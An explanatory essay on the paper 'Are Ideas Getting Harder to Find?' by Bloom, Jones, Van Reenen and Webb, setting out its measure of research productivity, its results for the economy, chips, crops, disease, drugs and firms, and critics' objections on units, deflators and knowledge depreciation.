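# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?": the evidence of Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, and its critics

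## What does the paper claim, and how does it measure research productivity?

Economists who study long-run growth trace much of it to new ideas, such as better seeds, smaller transistors and drugs that keep more patients alive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much growth a given number of researchers produces and whether that amount changes over time. They did this for the United States economy as a whole and for a range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort had risen substantially while growth per researcher had fallen sharply. Where growth has held steady, it is because the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset this fall.

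The argument rests on one line of accounting:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is calculated as growth divided by the number of researchers, since nobody observes it directly. If one million researchers once sustained growth of 2 percent a year, and the same growth now takes two million, research productivity has halved. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) described this method as applying Robert Solow's growth accounting to the production of ideas. It shares the weakness of all such accounting, because every influence left out of the two measured series ends up in the ratio. The ratio would fall if problems became harder, but also if companies spent research money on defending their market position or if basic research declined. The authors mention the last two as possible explanations.

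For the whole economy, "growth" in this equation means growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For a single product, the authors use a measure closer to the researchers' work, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop. They use "idea output" as a general term for whatever they take research to produce in each case.

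Bloom et al. measure research input by the number of effective researchers rather than by a headcount. They divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers (in practice, the average income of American men with at least four years of college), which gives the number of such workers the money could hire. This converts spending into numbers of people, the unit used in the theory they set out to test.

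### The assumption under test

Let A stand for the level of technology and S for the number of effective researchers. Many growth models contain the equation

growth rate of A = α × S

in which α is research productivity and does not change. A fixed number of researchers can then sustain a fixed percentage rate of growth for ever. This is the constant-productivity hypothesis. Paul Romer's model of 1990 has this form, as does the one that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, and Bloom and colleagues put the "overwhelming majority" of the previous decade's growth papers in the same class.

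The assumption appealed to economists partly because it was convenient, but more because of what it implies about policy. If research productivity, α, is constant, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers by a tenth also permanently raises the growth rate by a tenth, for example from 2 percent to 2.2 percent. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats constant research productivity and permanent growth effects as equivalent, so evidence against the first is evidence against the second.

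### The result for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measured aggregate idea output as average US TFP growth in each decade from the 1930s, with 2000 to 2014 as the last period. They measured research as investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, divided by the wage. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films.

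Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the number of effective researchers in the United States rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth drifted down. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, an average of 5.1 percent a year. If it had stayed constant, TFP growth would also have risen 23-fold, from 2 percent a year to 46 percent, for example. At the measured rate of decline, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant.

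The 41-fold fall in research productivity combines a 23-fold rise in research effort with a slowdown in TFP growth by a factor of about 1.8. Economists disagree about whether the slowdown of recent decades is real and whether it will last, but the finding hardly depends on the answer, because research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold if TFP growth had not slowed at all. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research effort rose. It did edge up in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose.

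The main concern is therefore the research series. It covers only American spending, although ideas cross borders, and it includes films, which is odd for a measure of science. TFP is also imperfect, since it rises when workers and capital merely move to better uses. The authors acknowledge the problems with TFP and foreign research, but reply that reasonable adjustments would not change the basic point. That is a fair reply given the 23-fold rise in research, though it supports the direction of the trend better than the exact figure of 5.1 percent.

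### Why the authors turned to single products

The aggregate point predates the 2020 paper. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the "scale effects" in such models, where more research leads to faster growth, do not fit the record of the industrialised economies. Several theorists, including Howitt, responded in the late 1990s, which kept the assumption of constant research productivity viable for two decades.

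An economy might have 100 products and 1,000 researchers, with ten researchers improving each product by 2 percent a year. If the economy grows to 200 products and 2,000 researchers, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. An economist who looks only at the totals sees twice the research and the same growth, and concludes that research productivity has halved, but within each product line it is unchanged. So if the number of products grows along with the economy, aggregate figures cannot show whether research productivity within product lines has fallen.

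In his lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023) gave this reply as the reason for writing the paper. The authors responded by looking within individual product lines, dividing each product's growth by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity fell there too in nearly every case they examined.

Case studies alone can't rule out the opposite possibility, that research runs into diminishing returns within steam power, then electric power, then semiconductors, while the economy as a whole avoids them by always inventing the next field. The aggregate data are evidence against this. Suppose that no existing product can be improved and all growth comes from new ones, so that A is the number of products. If research productivity were constant, growth would still have to rise in step with the number of researchers, and it has not.

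Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap. The whole increase in research may have gone into improving existing products, while the number of people inventing new ones stayed flat. In that case, productivity in inventing new products could be constant. They think this unlikely because no growth model they know of produces such a division of labour in an economy with a rising population. Their reason is theoretical, and they leave the question to future research.

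### A model in which ideas do get harder to find

If research productivity is not constant, something has to replace α in the equation. The authors favour an approach that Jones proposed in 1995 and that economists call semi-endogenous growth:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Research productivity is now α × A^(−β), which shrinks as technology advances. It falls by β percent for each 1 percent rise in A. Setting β to zero gives the constant-productivity hypothesis again.

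Steady growth follows in two steps. For the left-hand side to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant too, so S has to grow exactly as fast as A^(−β) shrinks. A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

steady growth rate of A = (growth rate of researchers) / β

Growth now depends only on how fast the number of researchers increases, not on how many there are. When that number stops rising, growth fades towards zero.

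Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which TFP grows gives an estimate of β. In the aggregate, research productivity falls by about 5.1 percent a year and TFP grows by about 1.5 percent, so β is about 3.4. Research effort that grows at 4.3 percent a year would then support steady TFP growth of about 1.3 percent, slightly below the 1.5 percent average, which is consistent with slowing growth. The estimate attributes the entire decline in research productivity to the rising level of technology. If defensive research or poor management caused some of the decline, the true β is lower.

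The two equations give very different results if the number of researchers permanently doubles. Under constant research productivity, the growth rate also doubles permanently. With a β of 3.4, growth jumps at first and then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology about 23 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power 1/3.4), which is a valuable but one-time gain.

Jones drew a gloomy forecast from this framework. In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. US income per person has grown by 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and by his accounting population growth explains only about 0.3 percentage points of that. A rising share of people in research explains another 0.7 points, but that share cannot rise forever.

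His slides also discuss artificial intelligence. If machines perform a share *a* of research tasks, long-run growth becomes population growth divided by (β − *a*), so automation raises growth, and growth explodes if *a* reaches β. With β above 3, *a* cannot reach it in this version of the model, because a share cannot exceed 1. However, the model assumes that people still work in ordinary production, and the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of β.

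### Is percentage growth the right yardstick?

Bloom and colleagues deliberately measure progress in percentages. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given proportion, so a constant flow of ideas means constant exponential growth. They call this definition convenient and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

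Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find in the paper's "level-log specification", which sets the level of research against the logarithm of technology, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark. The blogger Scott Alexander went further, arguing in a passage that the blog Nintil quotes that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs "ought to be our null hypothesis", and that anything else is almost inconceivable. If he is right, the paper refutes an assumption that nobody should have held, but a great many growth theorists did hold it, and it led to the advice that research subsidies raise growth permanently.

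The objection has a version that can be checked. As A grows, 1 percent of A becomes a bigger thing. A researcher who adds the same absolute amount to technology every year will therefore show a falling percentage contribution, and no idea need have become harder to find. To see whether this is all that has happened, multiply both sides of the semi-endogenous equation by A and divide by S:

absolute gain per researcher = α × A^(1−β)

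If β is exactly 1, the absolute gain per researcher stays constant as technology advances, and the critics are right that the decline in research productivity comes from the choice of unit. The absolute gain rises if β is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

In the aggregate β is about 3.4, so the absolute gain per researcher also falls, as A^(−2.4). The same result follows without a model. TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year roughly triples the level of TFP over the seven decades, so a 41-fold fall in percentage terms is still a fall of about 14-fold in absolute terms.

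Nintil also questioned why β should be positive at all. CERN's machines are more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but physicists now build them with computers and better materials, and it is not obvious why projects should get harder faster than the tools improve. The exponent 1 − β captures the net effect of these two changes. Its aggregate value of −2.4 means that difficulty has grown much faster than the power of the tools, at least on the measured inputs. This value does not explain why, and Nintil admitted to having no good explanation either.

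Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, makes the most developed case against measuring productivity growth in percentages. Philippon fitted an exponential and a straight line to US TFP from 1947 to 1983 and used each to forecast the years to 2019. The exponential overshot, while the straight line, which adds about 0.025 a year to a 1947 level of 1, stayed close to the actual path. The additive model also did better in rolling forecasts ten years ahead, and when Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of truly exponential growth, it won by so wide a margin in only about 2 percent of them. It also did better in all 23 countries of a long international data set. But the yearly increment stepped up around 1930 in the United States, and around 1650 and 1830 in British data. Increments have therefore grown over the centuries, and a straight line that occasionally bends upwards is not so far from an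 exponential.

Philippon took the results to suggest a β of 1, the value at which a fixed research staff adds a fixed amount to TFP each year. But the tests use only TFP, not research inputs. The effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, so if the yearly increment was constant, the absolute gain per researcher fell 23-fold. A β of 1 can be right only if true research effort stayed roughly flat while recorded spending rose sharply. Philippon does object that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity. But for total effort to stay flat, the unrecorded part would have to have shrunk about as fast as the recorded part grew, and Philippon offers no evidence of that.

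For computer chips, the choice of measure does determine whether research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for chips, so the percentage gain per researcher has fallen steeply while the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip has risen.

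## What did it find for computer chips, crops, disease and firms?

Bloom and colleagues chose products with long records of both progress and the research aimed at it. They also considered the internal combustion engine, aircraft speed, the price of light, solar panels and genome sequencing, but could not measure the research behind them. Choosing cases this way favours established fields that kept good records, so they added two large samples of firms to check whether their case studies were unusual.

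### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, that is a growth rate of ln(2) / 2, or 35 percent a year, and the authors treat it as constant from 1971 to 2014.

In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measured the research behind it using the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies. They included early firms such as Fairchild because leaving them out would understate research in the 1970s and exaggerate the later rise. They used patent records to help separate chip research from the other work of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. They then divided the spending by the wage to get the effective number of researchers, which rose 18-fold.

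Density grew at the same rate throughout, so an 18-fold rise in effort means an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Spread over 43 years, this gives

annual decline = ln(18) / 43 ≈ 6.7 percent

or 6.8 percent with the authors' unrounded figure, which is slightly above 18. The half-life is ln(2) / 0.068, or about 10 years.

Chips also improve in ways that a transistor count misses. When Bloom and his coauthors measured output by TFP growth in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011, they found that research productivity fell by 3.2 to 6.1 percent a year, depending on whose research they included. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this literature for What's New Under the Sun, Matt Clancy looked at the research input instead. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of chip research aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent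 to about 5 percent, which he finds hard to believe.

Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, but the estimate of β, 7 / 35 or 0.2, suggests that chip research is not close to exhaustion. Each 1 percent rise in density lowers research productivity by only 0.2 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the whole economy. Research productivity fell quickly because density rose quickly, and density kept rising because companies increased their research by almost 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this was worth the cost because so many industries use computer chips.

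The semi-endogenous equation allows a rough estimate of what the additional researchers achieved. If their number had stayed at its 1971 level, A^0.2 would have risen by a constant 0.07 a year (0.2 × 0.35), from 1 to about 4 after 43 years. Density would then have risen about 1,000-fold (4^5), compared with the actual rise of about 3 million-fold, and its growth would have slowed to 9 percent a year by the end.

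Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that a year of progress adds to a chip rose 3 million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore accounted for roughly 160,000 times as many additional transistors as in 1971. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, made this objection to an early draft, which put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. DeLong calculated that chips had become about 32 million times denser, and found it odd to be surprised that doubling such a density takes 25 times as many people.

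Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, interprets a positive value of 1 − β to mean that past discoveries help researchers make further absolute gains. The value for chips is about 0.8, so ideas are getting harder to find only in terms of percentage growth. That decline still contradicts the hypothesis of constant research productivity, under which an 18-fold increase in researchers should have raised the annual growth rate of chip density from 35 percent to 630 percent.

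### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the authors measured research output as growth in the average yield per acre on American farms. They smoothed the yields to reduce the effect of weather and averaged growth over five-year periods. They preferred yield per acre to yield per farmer because machinery raises yield per farmer, whereas the research they could count goes into seeds and chemicals. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

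The narrow definition of research covers public and private work on the biology of the seed, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad definition adds crop protection, mainly better herbicides and pesticides. From 1969 to 2009, research productivity under the narrow definition fell by 9.9 percent a year for corn, 7.3 percent for soybeans, 6.1 percent for wheat and 3.4 percent for cotton. Under the broad definition, it fell by 6.2 percent a year for corn, 4.4 percent for soybeans and 3.3 percent for wheat, but rose by 1.3 percent for cotton.

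The crops differ partly because their yields followed different paths. Seed research on corn rose 23-fold and its productivity fell 52-fold, which means yield growth slowed by more than half. Wheat shows a similar slowdown. Growth in cotton yields almost tripled while research on cotton rose only 1.7-fold under the broad definition, so growth per researcher rose. What's New Under the Sun also points to long periods in which research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly flat and yields grew steadily, as the constant-productivity hypothesis predicts. Corn and soybeans had no such periods.

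The crop figures are partly estimates. Bloom and colleagues had data on how private seed research was divided among crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and they filled in the other years by linear interpolation. They had no direct data by crop for crop protection research, so they averaged three indirect measures. Errors in these estimates could change a rate by a percentage point or two, but they could hardly account for all of the 23-fold rise in corn research.

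Crop research also has aims besides yield. A pest-resistant plant may yield no more than its predecessor but save the farmer money on pesticide, and drought resistance adds nothing to the harvest in a wet year. If research has shifted toward such aims, yield growth understates what it produces. TFP in agriculture partly captures these other benefits, because it rises when farmers get the same harvest from fewer inputs. Using TFP growth as the measure of output, research productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1970 to 2007 for American agricultural research, and by 5.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2010 for global research. The American decline is slower than most of the declines found for crop yields, as one would expect if yield misses some of the benefits, but it still halves research productivity in 19 years.

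### Disease and new drugs

American life expectancy has risen in a fairly straight line, by a similar number of years each decade, so a percentage growth rate would suit it badly. The authors instead count the years of life that falling death rates from a disease save each year:

years saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × remaining life expectancy × percentage fall in its death rate

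If a disease causes 20 percent of deaths, people have 30 years left to live on average, and the death rate from the disease falls by 1 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 30 × 0.01 = 0.06 years of life per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. Research productivity is this gain divided by the amount of research on the disease.

For want of good spending figures by disease, the authors used PubMed, a database of medical literature. They counted either all publications on a disease or only those that report clinical trials. The results for the two cancer series run from 1975 to 2006 and those for heart disease from 1968 to 2011:

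- For cancer of all types, research productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year per publication and 5.1 percent per trial.
- For breast cancer, it fell by 6.8 percent per publication and 10.1 percent per trial.
- For heart disease, it fell by 3.7 percent per publication and 7.2 percent per trial.

The 0.6 percent figure is the closest any falling series comes to constant research productivity. Publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold over the period, and the years of life saved annually nearly kept pace, rising almost threefold. But for both cancer series, research productivity increased substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined, so a series that began in 1985 would show a steeper fall. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. For heart disease, the annual gain in years of life was about the same at the end as at the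 start, while publications rose fivefold and trials 24-fold.

The complaint about percentages in the chip case does not apply here, because the output is a number of years, but there are other doubts. Scientists who divide the same work among more papers raise measured research effort without doing more research. Fewer deaths also leave fewer years to save, so research on a disease that medicine has largely brought under control will look unproductive however good it is. People also live longer for reasons that have little to do with recent research, such as giving up smoking.

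New drugs provide another measure that does not rely on percentages. The authors counted the new molecular entities, drugs that are not versions of existing ones, that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. They divided that count by the drug industry's research spending, converted into effective researchers. Research effort grew by 6 percent a year from 1970 to 2015, while approvals showed little trend, and research productivity fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year.

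The measured decline for drugs depends heavily on the end date. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, or about 6.5 percent a year. It then more than doubled, helped by unusually many approvals in 2014 and 2015, which left an overall fall of about fivefold. It is unclear whether the number of good drugs also rose, because a simple count gives every drug the same weight and only two or three of a typical year's approvals become commercial successes.

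### Firms

The authors drew their sample of firms from Compustat, a database of the accounts of publicly traded companies. They started with 15,128 American firms that reported research spending after 1980. They measured a firm's research input as that spending divided by the wage, and its output as average annual growth over a decade in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker.

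The case for using sales to measure ideas comes from models in which a firm that becomes more productive hires workers and cuts prices until its sales per worker are no higher than other firms'. Better ideas then show up in the firm's size. Sales and employment also grow, on average, after a firm patents. But What's New Under the Sun calls these measures crude, because a company can also grow by entering a new market, and judges that the firm data would not be convincing on their own.

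Three rules determine which firms remain in the sample:

- A firm needs at least three annual growth figures in a decade.
- Its growth over that decade must be positive, since negative research productivity makes no sense in this framework.
- It must meet these conditions in at least two consecutive decades.

The last two "decades" run only from 2000 to 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, because the authors left out 2008 and 2009 to avoid the financial crisis. The rules leave 1,712 firms for comparing sales growth across two decades, 469 across three and 149 across four.

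Research productivity fell in all twelve samples of firms (four measures of output over two, three or four decades), at rates from 4.2 to 14.5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues put the average at about 9 percent, or a 2.5-fold fall every decade. Firms varied widely. In the two-decade sales sample, research productivity rose at 22 percent of firms and stayed roughly constant at only 3 percent (changing by less than 1 percent a year). Among firms observed for three decades, it rose at 12 percent.

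Excluding decades of negative growth could distort the trend, because it removes both firms that collapsed and firms that recovered. The authors tested this by setting every growth rate below 1 percent to 1 percent, which more than doubled the three-decade sales sample to 986 firms. The annual decline in research productivity changed only from 11.1 to 10.3 percent. When they also capped the growth rates of the same number of firms at the top, the decline was 8.9 percent.

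Outliers are another concern. Sales can rise by 500 percent in a year but cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so one exceptional year early in a firm's life can dominate its average for the decade. Using the median year instead of the mean reduces the annual decline in research productivity from 11.1 to 9.2 percent. Over the 20 years between the first and third decades, productivity then falls about sixfold instead of ninefold.

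None of these checks accounts for the age of the firms. The calculation follows the same companies for decades, and many companies grow fast when young and more slowly later, while their research budgets keep rising. Measured research productivity would then fall at these companies even if one founded in 2005 got as much growth from its researchers as one founded in 1975 did at the same age. Comparing firms of the same age in different decades would separate the effect of aging from that of ideas getting harder to find. Without that comparison, the firm results are weaker evidence about ideas than their steep rates of decline suggest.

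The authors also used confidential data from the Census of Manufacturing, which cover about 1,300 firms, including private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. Research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year in their benchmark calculation, or by 4.9 percent with extreme growth rates capped at both ends. These data avoid the bias towards listed companies, but they too follow surviving firms as they age. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) used Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that an additional dollar of research yielded more over time, while existing research lost its value faster. If so, part of the decline in firms' research productivity may come from competitors overtaking one another.

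### Where the "5 to 10 percent" range comes from

The table gives the annual change in research productivity for each case. The Compustat rows use firms observed for three decades.

| Output | Research counted | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | Semiconductor research | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Semiconductor TFP | Semiconductor research, several definitions | 1975–2011 | −3.2% to −6.1% |
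| Agricultural TFP | US | 1970–2007 | −3.7% |
| Agricultural TFP | Global | 1980–2010 | −5.5% |
| Corn yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% |
| Corn yield | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% |
| Soybean yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% |
| Soybean yield | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% |
| Cotton yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% |
| Cotton yield | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% |
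| Wheat yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% |
| Wheat yield | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% |
| New drugs approved | Drug industry research | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | Publications | 1975–2006 | −0.6% |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −5.1% |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | Publications | 1975–2006 | −6.8% |
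| Years of life saved, breast cancer | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −10.1% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | Publications | 1968–2011 | −3.7% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | Clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% |
| Compustat, sales | Firm's own research | 3 decades | −11.1% |
| Compustat, stock-market value | Firm's own research | 3 decades | −9.2% |
| Compustat, employment | Firm's own research | 3 decades | −14.5% |
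| Compustat, sales per worker | Firm's own research | 3 decades | −4.5% |
| Census of Manufacturing, sales | Firm's own research | 1982–2012 | −7.8% |

The range of 5 to 10 percent describes the averages for each type of evidence. The eight crop results average −4.9 percent and the six disease results −5.6 percent, close to the −5.1 percent for the whole economy. Chips are in the middle at −6.8 percent, and Compustat firms are at the upper end at −9 or −10 percent.

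Individual results vary more. Only 11 of the 24 rows show a decline of between 5 and 10 percent. Eight show a slower decline, including new drugs, American agriculture and cancer publications, and three show a faster one: breast cancer trials and the sales and employment of firms. The semiconductor TFP results fall on both sides of 5 percent, and only cotton, under the broad definition, shows an increase.

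Some of this variation comes from how narrowly the paper defines research. For every crop and every disease, the narrower definition gives lower productivity growth, because spending on seed research and the number of clinical trials grew faster than the wider categories that contain them. When medical researchers move from laboratory work to trials, the measured productivity of trials falls even if medicine as a whole advances as fast as before. The broader definitions avoid that problem but include work that has little to do with the measured output. With the broader definitions, research productivity for crops and diseases falls by 0.6 to 6.8 percent a year, with cotton still the exception.

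## Do the results depend on how research is counted and deflated?

For most of its results, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending in dollars by the average income of college-educated men. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million to employ 1,000 researchers at $50,000 each, and they raise productivity by 2 percent a year. A generation later, pay has doubled, so the laboratory spends $100 million on the same number of researchers, who still raise productivity by 2 percent a year. Growth per dollar has halved, although ideas have not become harder to find. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 researchers in both years, and so constant research productivity.

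Wages rise in the long run because the economy becomes more productive, so growth per dollar of research spending would fall even if the constant-productivity hypothesis were right. Adjusting for consumer prices would remove only part of this bias, since wages tend to rise faster than prices in a growing economy.

Laboratories also buy equipment and materials, and the authors divide that spending by the wage too. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use to justify this, the wage is a fixed share of output per worker. Research spending divided by the wage is then proportional to

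share of national income spent on research × number of workers

If the hypothesis is right, a country that keeps both of these constant should grow at a constant rate, whether it spends its research money on people or machines.

Dividing research spending by an average wage also weights researchers by talent. A scientist who earns half the average counts as half a researcher, so hiring weaker scientists raises the total by less than it raises the headcount. The weighting works only where pay follows ability. Nintil doubted that it does in universities, but thought competition forces chip companies to pay for results.

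### The wage series

Far more Americans attend college than in the past. If the average graduate is less able as a result, graduates' recorded wages have risen more slowly than they would have if graduates' ability had stayed constant. In that case, Bloom and his coauthors overstated both the growth of research and the fall in its productivity.

To test this, Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth. Wherever they measure research by spending, the annual decline in research productivity shrinks by one percentage point, to 4.1 percent for the whole economy and 5.8 percent for chips. At 4.1 percent, research productivity halves in about 17 years instead of 13. For chips to show no decline, the true wage would have to have grown 6.8 percentage points a year faster than the recorded one. After 43 years it would be 18 times the recorded wage, a gap too large for any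 plausible fall in the quality of graduates to explain.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb also deflated research spending by GDP per person instead of the wage of college-educated workers, because GDP per person does not depend on who goes to college. Research productivity then falls by 4.4 percent a year for the whole economy and 5.6 percent a year for computer chips.

Counting researchers instead of spending avoids the need for a deflator. The number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States has followed a very similar path to deflated spending. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number of researchers rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s. This also helps answer the objection that the main series leaves out foreign research, because the number of researchers abroad was rising too.

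The Census data on manufacturing firms include the number of scientists and engineers who work on research. When Bloom and colleagues measured research by this number, they found that research productivity fell by 6.0 percent a year, compared with 7.8 percent when they used spending deflated by the graduate wage. Most of the decline therefore remains when no wage series is used. The difference suggests that spending per scientist grew faster than the graduate wage, perhaps because laboratories bought more equipment.

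### Whose research counts

For chips, the choice of companies matters more than the choice of deflator. The working paper by Bloom and colleagues gives several alternatives to the 18-fold baseline:

- The narrow definition weights every company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Research productivity falls 8-fold, or 4.8 percent a year.
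- The broad definition includes all the research of specialised chip companies and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM. With half weight for conglomerates and for newer companies that make products such as memory chips, research productivity falls 26-fold, or 7.6 percent a year.
- With Intel alone, under the narrow definition, it falls 347-fold, or 13.6 percent a year.

The Intel figure is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve chips. In 1971 Intel was a small company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, and its research budget grew enormously as it became the market leader. An industry total avoids this problem as long as it includes the companies that Intel displaced.

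Nintil objected that Intel still dominates the industry data, so the results may reflect Intel getting worse at finding ideas rather than ideas getting harder to find. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while that of its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on one speed test, while Intel's improved only 1.5-fold. However, AMD had its chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, so AMD's research budget leaves out much of the research behind them.

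Nintil therefore repeated the calculation for TSMC and chip-equipment manufacturers, leaving out companies that design chips. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, while the graduate wage rose from $48,450 to $92,898, so the effective number of researchers rose 8.11-fold. Nintil set out to question the paper's result but concluded that it stands.

Nintil likened this figure to the paper's narrow estimate, which is also about eightfold. But the narrow estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20. If chip density grew by 35 percent a year throughout, research productivity for this group fell by

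ln(8.11) / 20 ≈ 10.5 percent a year

which is faster than the baseline, not slower. The figure probably exaggerates the trend, because TSMC took over manufacturing from other companies and its budget grew partly for that reason. Still, leaving out Intel does not rescue constant research productivity.

Nintil also tried consumer prices as the deflator and calculated that research rose by a factor of 15 / 1.8 = 8.3. The divisor should be 1.555, because Nintil cites inflation of 55.5 percent, and the factor is then 9.6. This correction strengthens Nintil's conclusion.

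### Duplicated work

Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many discoveries if some of them pursue the same idea. Economists represent this by replacing the number of researchers, S, with S^λ, where λ (lambda) is below 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the useful input by only 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

For chips, the 18-fold rise in researchers becomes 18^0.75, or about 9-fold. Since density grew at a constant rate, the annual decline in research productivity is three-quarters of the original:

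0.75 × 6.8 percent = 5.1 percent

The half-life rises from 10 to 14 years. A decline remains for any λ above zero, and at zero additional researchers would contribute nothing.

Bloom and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main results. They argued that wages already adjust for weaker recruits, that a gradual expansion of research should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and that economists have no agreed value for λ. A λ below 1 would also contradict the hypothesis they were testing, because doubling the number of researchers would then no longer double the growth rate.

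The table compares the annual change in research productivity under these alternatives. The first three columns come from the published article and its appendix, and the last from the 2017 working paper.

| Case | Baseline | Wage growth +1 point | GDP per person as deflator | λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −5.1% | −4.1% | −4.4% | −4.1% |
| Chip density | −6.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% | −5.1% |
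| Corn, seeds only | −9.9% | −8.9% | −8.7% | −7.9% |
| Wheat, seeds and crop protection | −3.3% | −2.3% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.4% | +1.6% |
| New drugs approved | −3.5% | −2.5% | −2.4% | −2.0% |
| All cancers, publications | −0.6% | no deflator | no deflator | +0.4% |
| Compustat sales, 3 decades | −11.1% | −10.1% | −10.3% | −9.4% |

Only the result for cancer publications changes sign. With a λ of 3/4, the 3.5-fold rise in publications counts as a 2.6-fold rise, which is smaller than the rise in years of life saved.

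### Knowledge that wears out

Dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers assumes that research raises growth quickly. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) argued in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this assumption undermines the whole measure. A new crop variety can take decades to develop and spread, and it later loses value as pests adapt or better varieties replace it.

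Their alternative treats research as an investment in a stock of knowledge, K:

TFP = c × K^b

Here c and b are constants, and K is a weighted sum of past research spending. The weights start near zero, rise as farmers adopt the results, and fall as the knowledge becomes obsolete. One standard version for agriculture spreads the effect over 35 years, and another over 50. Studies of industrial research usually assume that the effect is almost immediate and then shrinks by about 15 percent a year.

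Suppose knowledge loses 15 percent of its value a year and a country spends $100 million a year on research. The stock of knowledge settles at 100 / 0.15, or $667 million, where each year's research just replaces the $100 million lost. Productivity then stops growing, so growth per researcher is zero, even though each researcher adds as much to the stock as ever.

If research grows by 5 percent a year, the stock also grows by 5 percent a year in the long run. If b is 0.3, TFP then grows by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percent a year. Growth is steady while the number of researchers doubles every 14 years, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it halves every 14 years. Alston and Pardey would say that research productivity has not changed, because the weights are constant.

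In this example, the two sides disagree largely about what to call productive. The semi-endogenous equation gives the same steady growth with a β of 1/0.3, or 3.3, close to the estimate of 3.4 for the whole economy. Both models imply that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. With a fixed research budget, growth eventually stops altogether in Alston and Pardey's model, whereas it fades gradually in the semi-endogenous one. Alston and Pardey accept that growth per unit of research has fallen, and write that they would have "much less quarrel" with a paper about exponential growth rather than ideas.

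Their own calculation for the whole economy supports the measured trend. They deflated research spending by a price index for research instead of the graduate wage, and found that growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the 41-fold fall in the original. They also objected that the original measures a stock of research capital instead of annual effort, but this seems mistaken because the series records gross investment, which is an annual flow.

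The delay matters less than the depreciation. If research grows at a constant rate, using the number of researchers from 20 years ago lowers the input in every year by the same proportion and leaves the trend unchanged. Bloom and colleagues allow for short delays. Their appendix compares semiconductor TFP with research five years earlier, and for agriculture they compare research with growth over the following five years. Longer delays would change the result only where research growth had sped up or slowed down.

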